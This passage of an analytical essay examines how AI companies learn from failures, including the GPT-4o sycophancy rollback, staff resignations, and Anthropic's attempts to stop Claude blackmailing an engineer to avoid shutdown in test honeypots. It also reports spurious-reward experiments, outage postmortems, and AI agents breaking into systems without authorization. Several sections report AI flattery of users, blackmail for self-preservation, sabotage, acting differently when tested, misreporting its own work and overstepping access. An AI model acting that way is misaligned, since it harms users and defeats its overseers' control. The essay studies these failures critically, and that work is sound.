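OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one such account. It describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

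To adjust a model, OpenAI has it write responses, rates them with several reward signals, and makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company initially thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

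Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks make up 15% of the total rating, the frank answer wins by 0.755 to 0.645. But if three changes each take 15% of the weight from the main signal, and each gives the two answers the same scores as the clicks do, the flattering answer wins by 0.735 to 0.665. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would have found the frank answer ahead every time.

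In offline evaluations, OpenAI ran the combined update on standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving each to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some felt its behavior was slightly off.

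None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. If any of those researchers suspected that the update was flawed but had no part in reviewing it, that would have been role-constrained learning. OpenAI's account doesn't indicate whether this happened.

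The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because some testers were uneasy. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Two readings of the launch

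The launch fits audience learning, because testers reported that the model seemed wrong and OpenAI released it anyway. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, calls this the biggest miss, because OpenAI trusted automated tests and A/B results over the people who had used the model.

Accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI says that sycophancy did not come up explicitly in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But The Decoder, summarizing reporting by The New York Times, says a team responsible for the model's tone warned against the release and called the new version too "sycophantic". If The Decoder's account is right, managers overrode an accurate diagnosis. If OpenAI's is right, the testers knew that something was wrong but not what, so what they had learned was somewhat ambiguous, and the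 company also failed to act on it. OpenAI knows what its testers wrote, but it also had a reason to make the warning sound vague.

Even a vague warning can be worth acting on. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, most of them encouraging, and thinks researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. He regards the launch of the sycophantic model as an honest error, and disagrees with people in the field who thought OpenAI had made it flattering on purpose.

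Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the sound ones. When they are uneasy, the chance of a flaw is about 23%. Managers who ignored every such warning would be correct about three times in four, and might well conclude that testers worry too much. Waiting would still be better if releasing a flawed update did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as delaying a sound one. That condition is easily met when hundreds of millions of people use the product and waiting means keeping the old version for a few more weeks.

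The A/B test should not have reassured anyone about sycophancy. A good result is evidence against a flaw only if flawed models tend to do worse on the test. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model could be expected to do at least as well as a frank one. Jack in the Box's headquarters made a similar mistake when it judged a patty largely by its texture.

On the other reading, OpenAI completed the learning cycle, but late. Within days of the launch, users' responses had changed what managers believed, and they withdrew the update and promised new checks. They corrected the mistake much faster than most of the organizations in earlier sections did. Willison criticized OpenAI's first account as thin but compared its second to a good postmortem of a computer outage.

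Both readings can be right, because they describe different passes through the learning cycle. In the first, the testers' doubts did not affect the launch. In the second, the response to the released model led OpenAI to roll it back. But the rollback by itself did not give testers more influence over launch decisions. To find out whether OpenAI fixed that problem, we have to look at what happened when its staff next raised doubts.

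### The promise to block a launch

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, improve its other tests, and explain the known limitations of each update. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was hard to quantify and the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used tests of deception mainly to track progress.

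This last promise bears most directly on audience learning, and there is good evidence that OpenAI later acted in line with it. In September 2026 the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers had raised concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The company had been aiming for an October release.

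Researchers objected, the company dropped a planned release, and its head of safety systems publicly cited the same problems as the reason. This is close to the evidence the table lists against audience learning.

This case was easier than GPT-4o because the new model had done badly on formal tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people would want, so the test results agreed with the researchers' judgment. The harder part of the promise was to act on people's judgment when the test results looked good. OpenAI was also under much more pressure in 2026. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had entered government websites without authorization, and technology executives were about to meet President Trump. Managers might have held the model back even if they had learned nothing from the GPT-4o episode.

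An earlier decision is more reassuring about the company's ability to learn from problems before they affect the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which a limited number of people used inside the company. They saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. Before a public launch, OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is the company's own account, presented as support for its approach, but it describes specific changes made in response to those failures.

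Neither decision shows whether OpenAI kept its other promises, such as offering volunteers early trials or giving more weight to hands-on testing. Outsiders could confirm the trials fairly easily, but they would have a much harder time finding out how much weight a tester's opinion carried in a meeting.

### What the 2026 resignations show

Several people left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 and criticized the companies publicly, but they left for different reasons, so their departures can't all be treated as warnings that managers ignored. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). Gizmodo links Caitlin Kalinowski's departure from OpenAI to the company's deal with the Pentagon. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that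 the world was in peril but didn't specify why he was leaving. Disputes over advertising and military contracts matter, but they aren't cases of staff finding a fault in a model and failing to get it fixed.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

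Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that Coxon was correct about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger largely shared Coxon's belief and stayed at the company, which suggests that the belief wasn't stuck at the bottom of the organization, as the nurses' knowledge of the linen shortage was. If people throughout a company see the danger but think that stopping alone would achieve nothing, a better way of reporting concerns won't change what they do.

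Anthropic did act around that time. Fortune reported on September 2, days before Coxon resigned, that the company had paused some training after rogue AI agents hacked other systems. In *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Сизов (2026) describes how Coxon's comments led to a wider debate in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented a plan for more careful development. Coxon may have helped bring about that plan, or Amodei may already have been working on it, which makes this a case of audience learning as Kim describes it.

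David Robinson, who left OpenAI soon afterward, had a different complaint. He had helped draft the company's framework for managing severe risks and overseen safety reports for 12 major launches. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He objected that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

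Robinson was therefore objecting to how OpenAI learns, not claiming that it never does. He and the company largely agree on the facts of how it learns. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, which is why the company releases systems step by step. Robinson and the company disagree about whether the failures along the way are acceptable. Withdrawing a flattering chatbot after a few days is a tolerable way to learn. A break-in at another company is harder to accept, and one happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If a failure did permanent damage, the lesson would come too late to prevent it.

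OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The Astra decision, announced five days before the essay appeared, supports the claim about pausing training or holding models back. It doesn't settle whether the failures that get through are becoming more serious.

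A resignation is good evidence that someone with inside knowledge was worried or unhappy enough to give up a job. If the person names a particular warning, its date and the reply, others can try to check the account. Without those details, a resignation can't show that the company blocked a lesson. The person may never have reported the problem, or managers may have considered it carefully and disagreed, perhaps rightly.

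Some readers suspect the motives of people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, quotes people online who want anyone who does so to disclose how much stock they own and have sold. Money makes it easier to resign and speak out, which helps explain who does but gives little reason to think they are wrong. It also means that silence from colleagues who still need their jobs is weak evidence that they are satisfied.

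Public resignations are a poor measure of how often a company ignores staff concerns. Suppose one company has 5,000 employees and another has 1,000, and each employee raises one serious concern. If the first company ignores 10% of the concerns and the second ignores 50%, each ignores 500. If 2% of the people ignored resign publicly, each company will have ten public resignations, although the second is five times as likely to ignore a concern. People whose warnings led to a change are less likely to resign over them, so the public also hears less about the cases where the company acted.

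Dismissals are just as hard to interpret. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI said that it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, replied that it was crucial to know what type of information was involved. If the three were trying to pass on a warning, their dismissal could discourage others from speaking up, but if they leaked trade secrets, the dismissal may have had little to do with learning. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

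### Passing every check and still failing

Robinson oversaw reports on whether models were safe to launch, and he left believing that the company still wasn't careful enough. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that an organization can complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster.

"Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept an unsafe practice because nothing terrible has come of it. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or intending harm. The paper describes four mechanisms behind it. Pressure to produce puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait. People take past success as proof of safety, which is a form of superstitious learning. Divided work and layers of management keep warnings from those who could act on them, as in the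 hospitals where nurses lacked linen. Outside inspectors grow too close to the companies they inspect.

The evidence comes from three disasters. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had recorded damage to the seals in its booster rockets, but each safe flight made the next one easier to approve. The night before the launch, they argued that it was too cold to go ahead, and managers overruled them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had become used to handling small anomalies informally, and a combination they had never trained for led to a partial meltdown. Boeing made a flight-control system on its 737 MAX more powerful while letting it rely on a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the regulator, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019.

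The Challenger disaster is enough to show that completing a safety process doesn't guarantee safety. The GPT-4o launch is a much milder example from AI. OpenAI ran its tests and consulted its experts, but still released a model that it withdrew within days. The process failed because the tests didn't measure the relevant fault and OpenAI gave too little weight to the people who had sensed it.

The burden of proof shifted in that case too, since the company asked whether the testers' doubts were enough to stop the launch instead of whether the evidence justified it. A month earlier, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had criticized the company's post on safety for similarly leaning toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

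Barkett and colleagues' larger claim, that AI companies are predisposed to this kind of drift, has much weaker support because they argue for it by analogy with the three disasters. They chose organizations that had already failed and that investigators had studied closely, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often the same conditions end in failure. If 100 organizations had all four mechanisms and three suffered a disaster, someone who studied only those three would find the mechanisms every time and learn nothing about the other 97. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in all five industries it covered. This makes it more likely that AI companies have the problem too, but it also suggests that many organizations have it without suffering a catastrophe.

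The analogy fits some cases better than others. The paper states that in all three cases, people raised concerns through the proper channels and others overruled them. That describes Challenger well, but in the paper's own account of Three Mile Island, the important information never reached anyone with the authority to use it. The learning cycle broke at different points in these two cases, and a formal right to object would have helped more with Challenger than with Three Mile Island.

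Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with normalization but doesn't prove it, and that resignations and revised safety policies could also come from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest looking at when policies change, because a company that is learning would change its rules when it gets new information about safety, while one that is normalizing risk would loosen them when a competitor gets ahead.

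By that standard, OpenAI's behavior after the GPT-4o launch looks more like learning, because the company promised stricter rules after a failure and later held back a model after bad test results. But two decisions are too few to show a trend, and delays don't rule out normalization. NASA had postponed launches several times before Challenger, and according to the paper, the slipping schedule added to the pressure to fly.

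## When AI developers misread the cause of a failure or a fix

A company can act on every warning from its staff and still learn the wrong lesson from the result. When a model misbehaves, its developers have to work out why, change something, and then judge whether the change helped. They can mistake the cause and fix something harmless, or trust a fix that does very little.

### A good score from a narrow fix

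In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to remove this behavior. The researchers measured it with "honeypots", scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. Across three kinds of honeypot (blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

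The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it resisted the temptation. This had surprisingly little effect. They then had Claude write its answers with extra instructions to consider its ethical obligations, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these answers worked much better. Finally, they tried a quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The table shows the results and the size of each dataset in tokens (words or pieces of words).

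| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude resisting similar honeypots | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in larger quantity | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advising users on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets are equally good by these scores, but they differed in Anthropic's held-out audit, which tests a model on situations unlike those in its training. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehavior in the audit, while the advice dataset produced the best overall result. A developer going by these scores alone might well choose the honeypots, because they look more like the problem.

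From the honeypot score alone, Anthropic would therefore have concluded that it had nearly eliminated Claude's misaligned behavior, when it had mostly trained Claude to pass that test. This would have been superstitious learning in Levitt and March's broad sense, because the training did lower the score, but not by making the model behave better in general. A restaurant would make the same mistake if it repaired only the grill that the inspector measures and then took a good inspection as proof that all its grills were hot enough. It could also no longer rely on inspections to reveal problems with its other grills, and Kutasov and colleagues make the same point about training on the test. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, a problem that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises about Claude Sonnet 4.5.

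Anthropic released two models it had trained on honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 and Claude 4.6 models. This comparison supports the same conclusion as the controlled experiments, but it is weaker evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

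Even the successful dataset would be easy to misunderstand. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehavior rate on the honeypots was 19%, barely better than with no added data. When they instead skipped an earlier step that improved the users' questions, it was 2%, within the margin of error. Another company might hear that advice on dilemmas makes models safer, copy the idea without the rewriting, and get almost none of the benefit.

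The benefit may also depend on earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents used in an earlier training stage. A developer who compared only the final stage could not explain the difference.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since training on advice about dilemmas can generalize better than training on honeypots and still fail to generalize to many situations. But the remark is a reason to be careful with the May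 result. A held-out audit covers more situations than the honeypots but not every situation, so a fix that passes it may still be narrow in ways it doesn't measure.

### What made Claude blackmail people

Finding a fix that works is easier than finding out what went wrong. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. First, Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded the wrong behavior. Second, training meant to make Claude more capable might have had a bad side effect. Third, the safety training might have had a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. When Claude had to use tools and act for itself, it might have fallen back on patterns from its original training data, which includes much science fiction about sinister machines.

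They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Much of their evidence is that remedies aimed at the gap worked. Better safety data reduced misbehavior. In one experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But a remedy can work without reversing the cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

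In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. One would expect this if safety training had shaped a character called Claude without changing the model's general predictions about how AIs behave.

The evidence against the other two explanations is uneven. The researchers further trained several versions of a smaller model by trial and error, and alignment kept improving, even in the version without the special data. If Anthropic's training in good behavior had been rewarding blackmail, more of it should have reduced alignment. But these runs used only harmlessness exercises, so they provide little evidence about whether capability training was to blame. Comparing models with and without capability training would have been a better test.

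The gap may still be the right answer, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge how much they don't understand. Their stories featured characters with good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and staying calm, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. Their openness resembles the humble learning that Zollo saw at Intel.

### Rewards that a coin toss could match

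Developers may not notice when their training signal is worthless. When Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model a worthless signal in *Spurious Rewards*, its scores rose sharply.

In a common method of teaching models mathematics, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores correct answers 1 and all others 0, and training makes the kinds of answers that scored 1 more likely. Shao and colleagues used this method, and also tried replacing the program's check with the equivalent of a coin toss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, began with 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards given only for matching a known wrong answer by 24.1.

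A team that tried a new reward on this model would probably have seen a large gain and credited the reward. This closely resembles Levitt and March's case in which every routine succeeds. Like the teacher who uses a new method with every student, the team would have lacked the right comparison, which is the same training with random rewards. Even perfectly correct rewards added only about 8 points more than random ones.

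Other models, including Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, generally improved little with random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues then tried two published training methods on a range of models. One treats the model's own most common answer as correct, and the other trains on a single example. Both produced strong gains on Qwen models but often none on the others.

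Many papers in the field had relied mainly or entirely on Qwen. A higher Qwen score is poor evidence for any of their methods. The methods could still be useful, because a good reward would raise Qwen's score too.

Correct rewards were clearly better on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. These problems appeared after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the Qwen model's score on them by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

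### Why noise helped

The researchers' own explanation begins with the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code in its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Before training with random rewards, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After the training, 95.6% of its answers contained code.

If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points. That is a little under half the gain from random rewards, so either the code also became more accurate or something else improved. A more direct test supports both possibilities. Making the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training, while the same sentence cut one Llama model's score by more than 21 points. But when the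 researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no code, the score on MATH-500 rose as much as before.

Shao and colleagues point to a safety limit called clipping to explain why random rewards would favor code, or any other behavior. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a certain fraction. With a limit of one fifth, a token that starts at 2% gets no further push above 2.4% or below 1.6%. A token that starts at 90% gets no further push below 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so a limit that stops only the falls makes likely tokens even likelier. The model drifts toward whatever it already tended to do, and this model already tended to write code, which happened to help.

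When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, the steady improvement disappeared. However, repeat runs without clipping varied a lot, and some improved by chance. In June 2025, they called the exact mechanism a topic for future work. By February 2026, they had presented clipping as the explanation in their revised abstract.

*Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) reproduced the main result but attributed it to contamination, the presence of the test problems in Qwen's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that the training triggers recall of stored answers. On this view,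 random rewards raised scores by improving the model's recall rather than its mathematical ability.

Contamination doesn't explain everything either. *Mirage or Method* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never wrote code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. The review describes a third explanation, that strong models benefit whatever their family. The reasons given are that clipping is too weak to carry a signal and that some models other than Qwen also improved. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports on an OLMo model trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem.

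The size of the gains is also uncertain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several papers in this area, including *Spurious Rewards*, for understating how well the models did before training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that the Qwen model's starting score was very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise it considerably. Some of the apparent learning may have been the model adopting a format that the test could score.

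*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The experiments corrected one superstition, the belief that a rising score on an old test shows a reward is working, but left ambiguity about why the score rose. Researchers can keep investigating because the models and methods are public. Outsiders would find it much harder to investigate a fault inside a company's product.

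### Three faults at once

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate, overlapping faults.

The first problem began on August 5, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long documents. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so one user could get poor responses repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing.

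The second fault began on August 25 and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third appeared at about the same time and could make Claude drop the most likely next word. Each fault affected different models and computer systems at different rates. At first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Even when complaints surged on August 29, its engineers did not immediately connect them with the traffic change.

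Ordinary tests had little chance of finding the first fault early. Suppose Claude normally scores 80% on a 1,000-question test but would score 60% on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall score would fall by 0.16 points, much less than the roughly 1.3 points it varies by chance. With 16% affected, it would fall by 3.2 points, which careful engineers might notice, but only if the test went through the same traffic system as users' requests. Anthropic later promised, among other changes, to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

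Some users accused Anthropic of making Claude worse on purpose, but the company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that commentators stressed how hard it is to run one model on three kinds of hardware. Much as with the kiosks, users could attribute the same bad answers to deliberate degradation or bad luck, depending on whether they already trusted Anthropic.

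Anthropic also revised its diagnosis after it thought it had finished. By September 9, it had declared two issues resolved (Willison, 2025). Three days later, its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added that the second issue had also affected Claude Opus 3. The engineers could not reproduce that fault in Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as well. This was sensible, although it means nobody will know whether Sonnet 4 had the fault.

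### The workaround that did two jobs

The third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next word when it should have chosen it, and added a workaround. By August 2025 they thought they had found the cause. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so two steps could rank different words as most likely. The engineers also had a short program that reproduced the problem.

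On August 26 they released code that dealt with the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second problem. To save time, Claude's software used an approximate method to find the most likely words. Under certain conditions this method returned completely wrong results, and those errors reached users once the workaround was removed.

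The engineers had found a real fault, and their program proved that it could make a word disappear, but not that it was the only cause. Their evidence was of the same kind as that of the scanner technician who restarted her computer, since the workaround would have seemed to work under either explanation. The safest check would have been to remove the workaround on a few machines first and watch. Yet a short trial might have missed the problem, because its appearance depended on irrelevant details, such as whether an engineer had a debugging tool running.

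The learning cycle therefore broke twice. First, the belief that the workaround had only one purpose was superstitious learning. Then, when the engineers acted on that belief, they added a new fault to two others, and the company was learning under ambiguity. McDonald's two-sided grill carried a similar risk. A manager who knows one good reason for a routine is in some ways more likely to remove it than a manager who knows none, because someone who knows the reason can check that it no longer applies.

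### What an outsider can check

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave a much more confident account of a failure that summer. On July 8, 2025, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, including praise for Adolf Hitler. Four days later, xAI said that an update had been active for 16 hours and had brought back outdated instructions. It said that its staff had run ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time, and had traced the behavior to a few lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

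This is plausible because the symptom was unmistakable, it began soon after a known change, and xAI could remove one line and see what Grok wrote. Anthropic had none of these advantages in August. The fact that xAI reached a diagnosis in four days and Anthropic took longer therefore doesn't show that xAI was hasty or that Anthropic's engineers were less able.

But xAI didn't publish how often Grok produced such posts with and without each line. An outsider could test the account by giving the same lines to a version of Grok. Offensive posts would support the account, but if none appeared, xAI could reply that the original model or the surrounding code was different, and the outsider couldn't check.

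xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, which goes further than such experiments can. If the posts stop when a line is removed, the line was necessary. The model may have been necessary too. Another company's model might have received the same instructions and been rude without praising Hitler. To clear the model, xAI would have needed to change the model and keep the instructions, and its account described only changes to the instructions. This part of the explanation was also the most convenient for the company, because instructions are much easier to replace than a model.

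Outsiders can check *Spurious Rewards* far more thoroughly. Its code and the models it used are public, and *Reasoning or Memorization* reported a replication the following month. Anthropic's postmortem falls between the two. It gave dates, rates and pieces of code, and the company sent a program that reproduces the fault in the approximate method to the engineers who had developed that method. Those engineers could confirm that the fault existed, but not that it caused any particular user's bad answer.

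### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In April 2026, seven months after that postmortem, Anthropic published another with a very similar story. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to three changes.

| Change | What Anthropic expected | What happened | Break |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4: less reasoning by default | Slightly weaker answers, much less waiting | Users said they preferred stronger answers; reversed April 7 | Learning under ambiguity (about success) |
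| March 26: clear old reasoning once after an idle hour | Cheaper, faster restarts | A bug cleared it at every turn, so Claude became forgetful; fixed April 10 | Learning under ambiguity (about causes) |
| April 16: an instruction to write less | Shorter answers of the same quality | One test showed a 3% drop; reversed April 20 | Superstitious learning |

Anthropic predicted the effect of the first change fairly well but misjudged which result its users would call a success. After complaints began, the company made the setting more visible, but most users didn't change it. People often keep a default without thinking about it, so this did not necessarily mean they approved, though managers who wanted to keep the change could have read it that way. The company gave more weight to the complaints.

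The second change was an ordinary bug that was hard to find. It had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one hid it in most sessions, even when staff tried the public version. The engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause.

In the third case, the company took a good test record as proof. One line of Claude's instructions limited the text between its actions to 25 words. After several weeks of internal testing, none of the company's chosen evaluations had shown a decline, and its staff felt confident. When they later removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

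That finding could itself be a false alarm. If a team runs 20 independent tests of a harmless change, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic didn't report how many tests it had run or how much the results of that one usually vary. Anthropic was still right to remove the line immediately, because if the line was harmless, removing it would do little more than make answers wordier. It would be less safe to conclude that short answers make models worse at programming.

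Another of its lessons has a similar weakness. The company gave the faulty code to Opus 4.7, which found the bug when it had enough surrounding code to read. Opus 4.6 did not find it. But the engineers already knew the bug was there, and a reviewer that objects to everything would also have passed this test. The result would be more informative with a count of false alarms on sound code.

In September 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and better ways to investigate complaints. In 2026 its tests again failed to reproduce the problem at first, and its staff again had trouble telling complaints from normal variation. The earlier faults were in the servers that run Claude, while the later ones were in the product built on top, and Anthropic quickly confirmed that its servers were fine. It therefore seems more likely that the company had learned a lesson about servers, when it needed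 one about overlapping changes, than that it had learned nothing. This is uncertain because the postmortem doesn't trace what became of the earlier promises.

### When the test environment shares the blame

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a more serious set of failures, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

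Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites poor operational security as a cause, along with two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The test environment and the model both contributed, as the hamburger chain and its meat supplier did. A company could truthfully blame either, and the simplest lesson would be to just fix the configuration.

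In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during testing, and the model still took unauthorized actions. A configuration error can't explain those actions, so Anthropic had good reason to look for causes beyond the configuration.

It is harder to say which break in the learning cycle allowed the failures. Anthropic had already described both of the models' faults in the reports it publishes with new models, so somebody there knew about them. If staff had asked for stricter precautions and managers hadn't responded, this was audience learning. If the company had tried to correct the faults and wrongly believed it had succeeded, it was superstitious learning. Everyone may also have understood the risk and relied on the simulation to contain it. Anthropic has published nothing that shows which of these happened.

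### Which mistakes come to light

Developers caught some of these misreadings themselves. Anthropic's engineers found that the workaround had a second purpose and that their tests had missed the harm from the shorter answers. Its researchers found that honeypot training didn't carry over. In each case, a further comparison contradicted the first conclusion.

Other misreadings are only suspected. Some papers that tested a reward on Qwen alone have probably credited it with a gain that random rewards would have matched, but identifying those papers would require repeating the work on other models. xAI may have been wrong to clear its model, and Anthropic may have been wrong about what made Claude blackmail people. The evidence leaves room for doubt about both conclusions but falls well short of showing that either is false.

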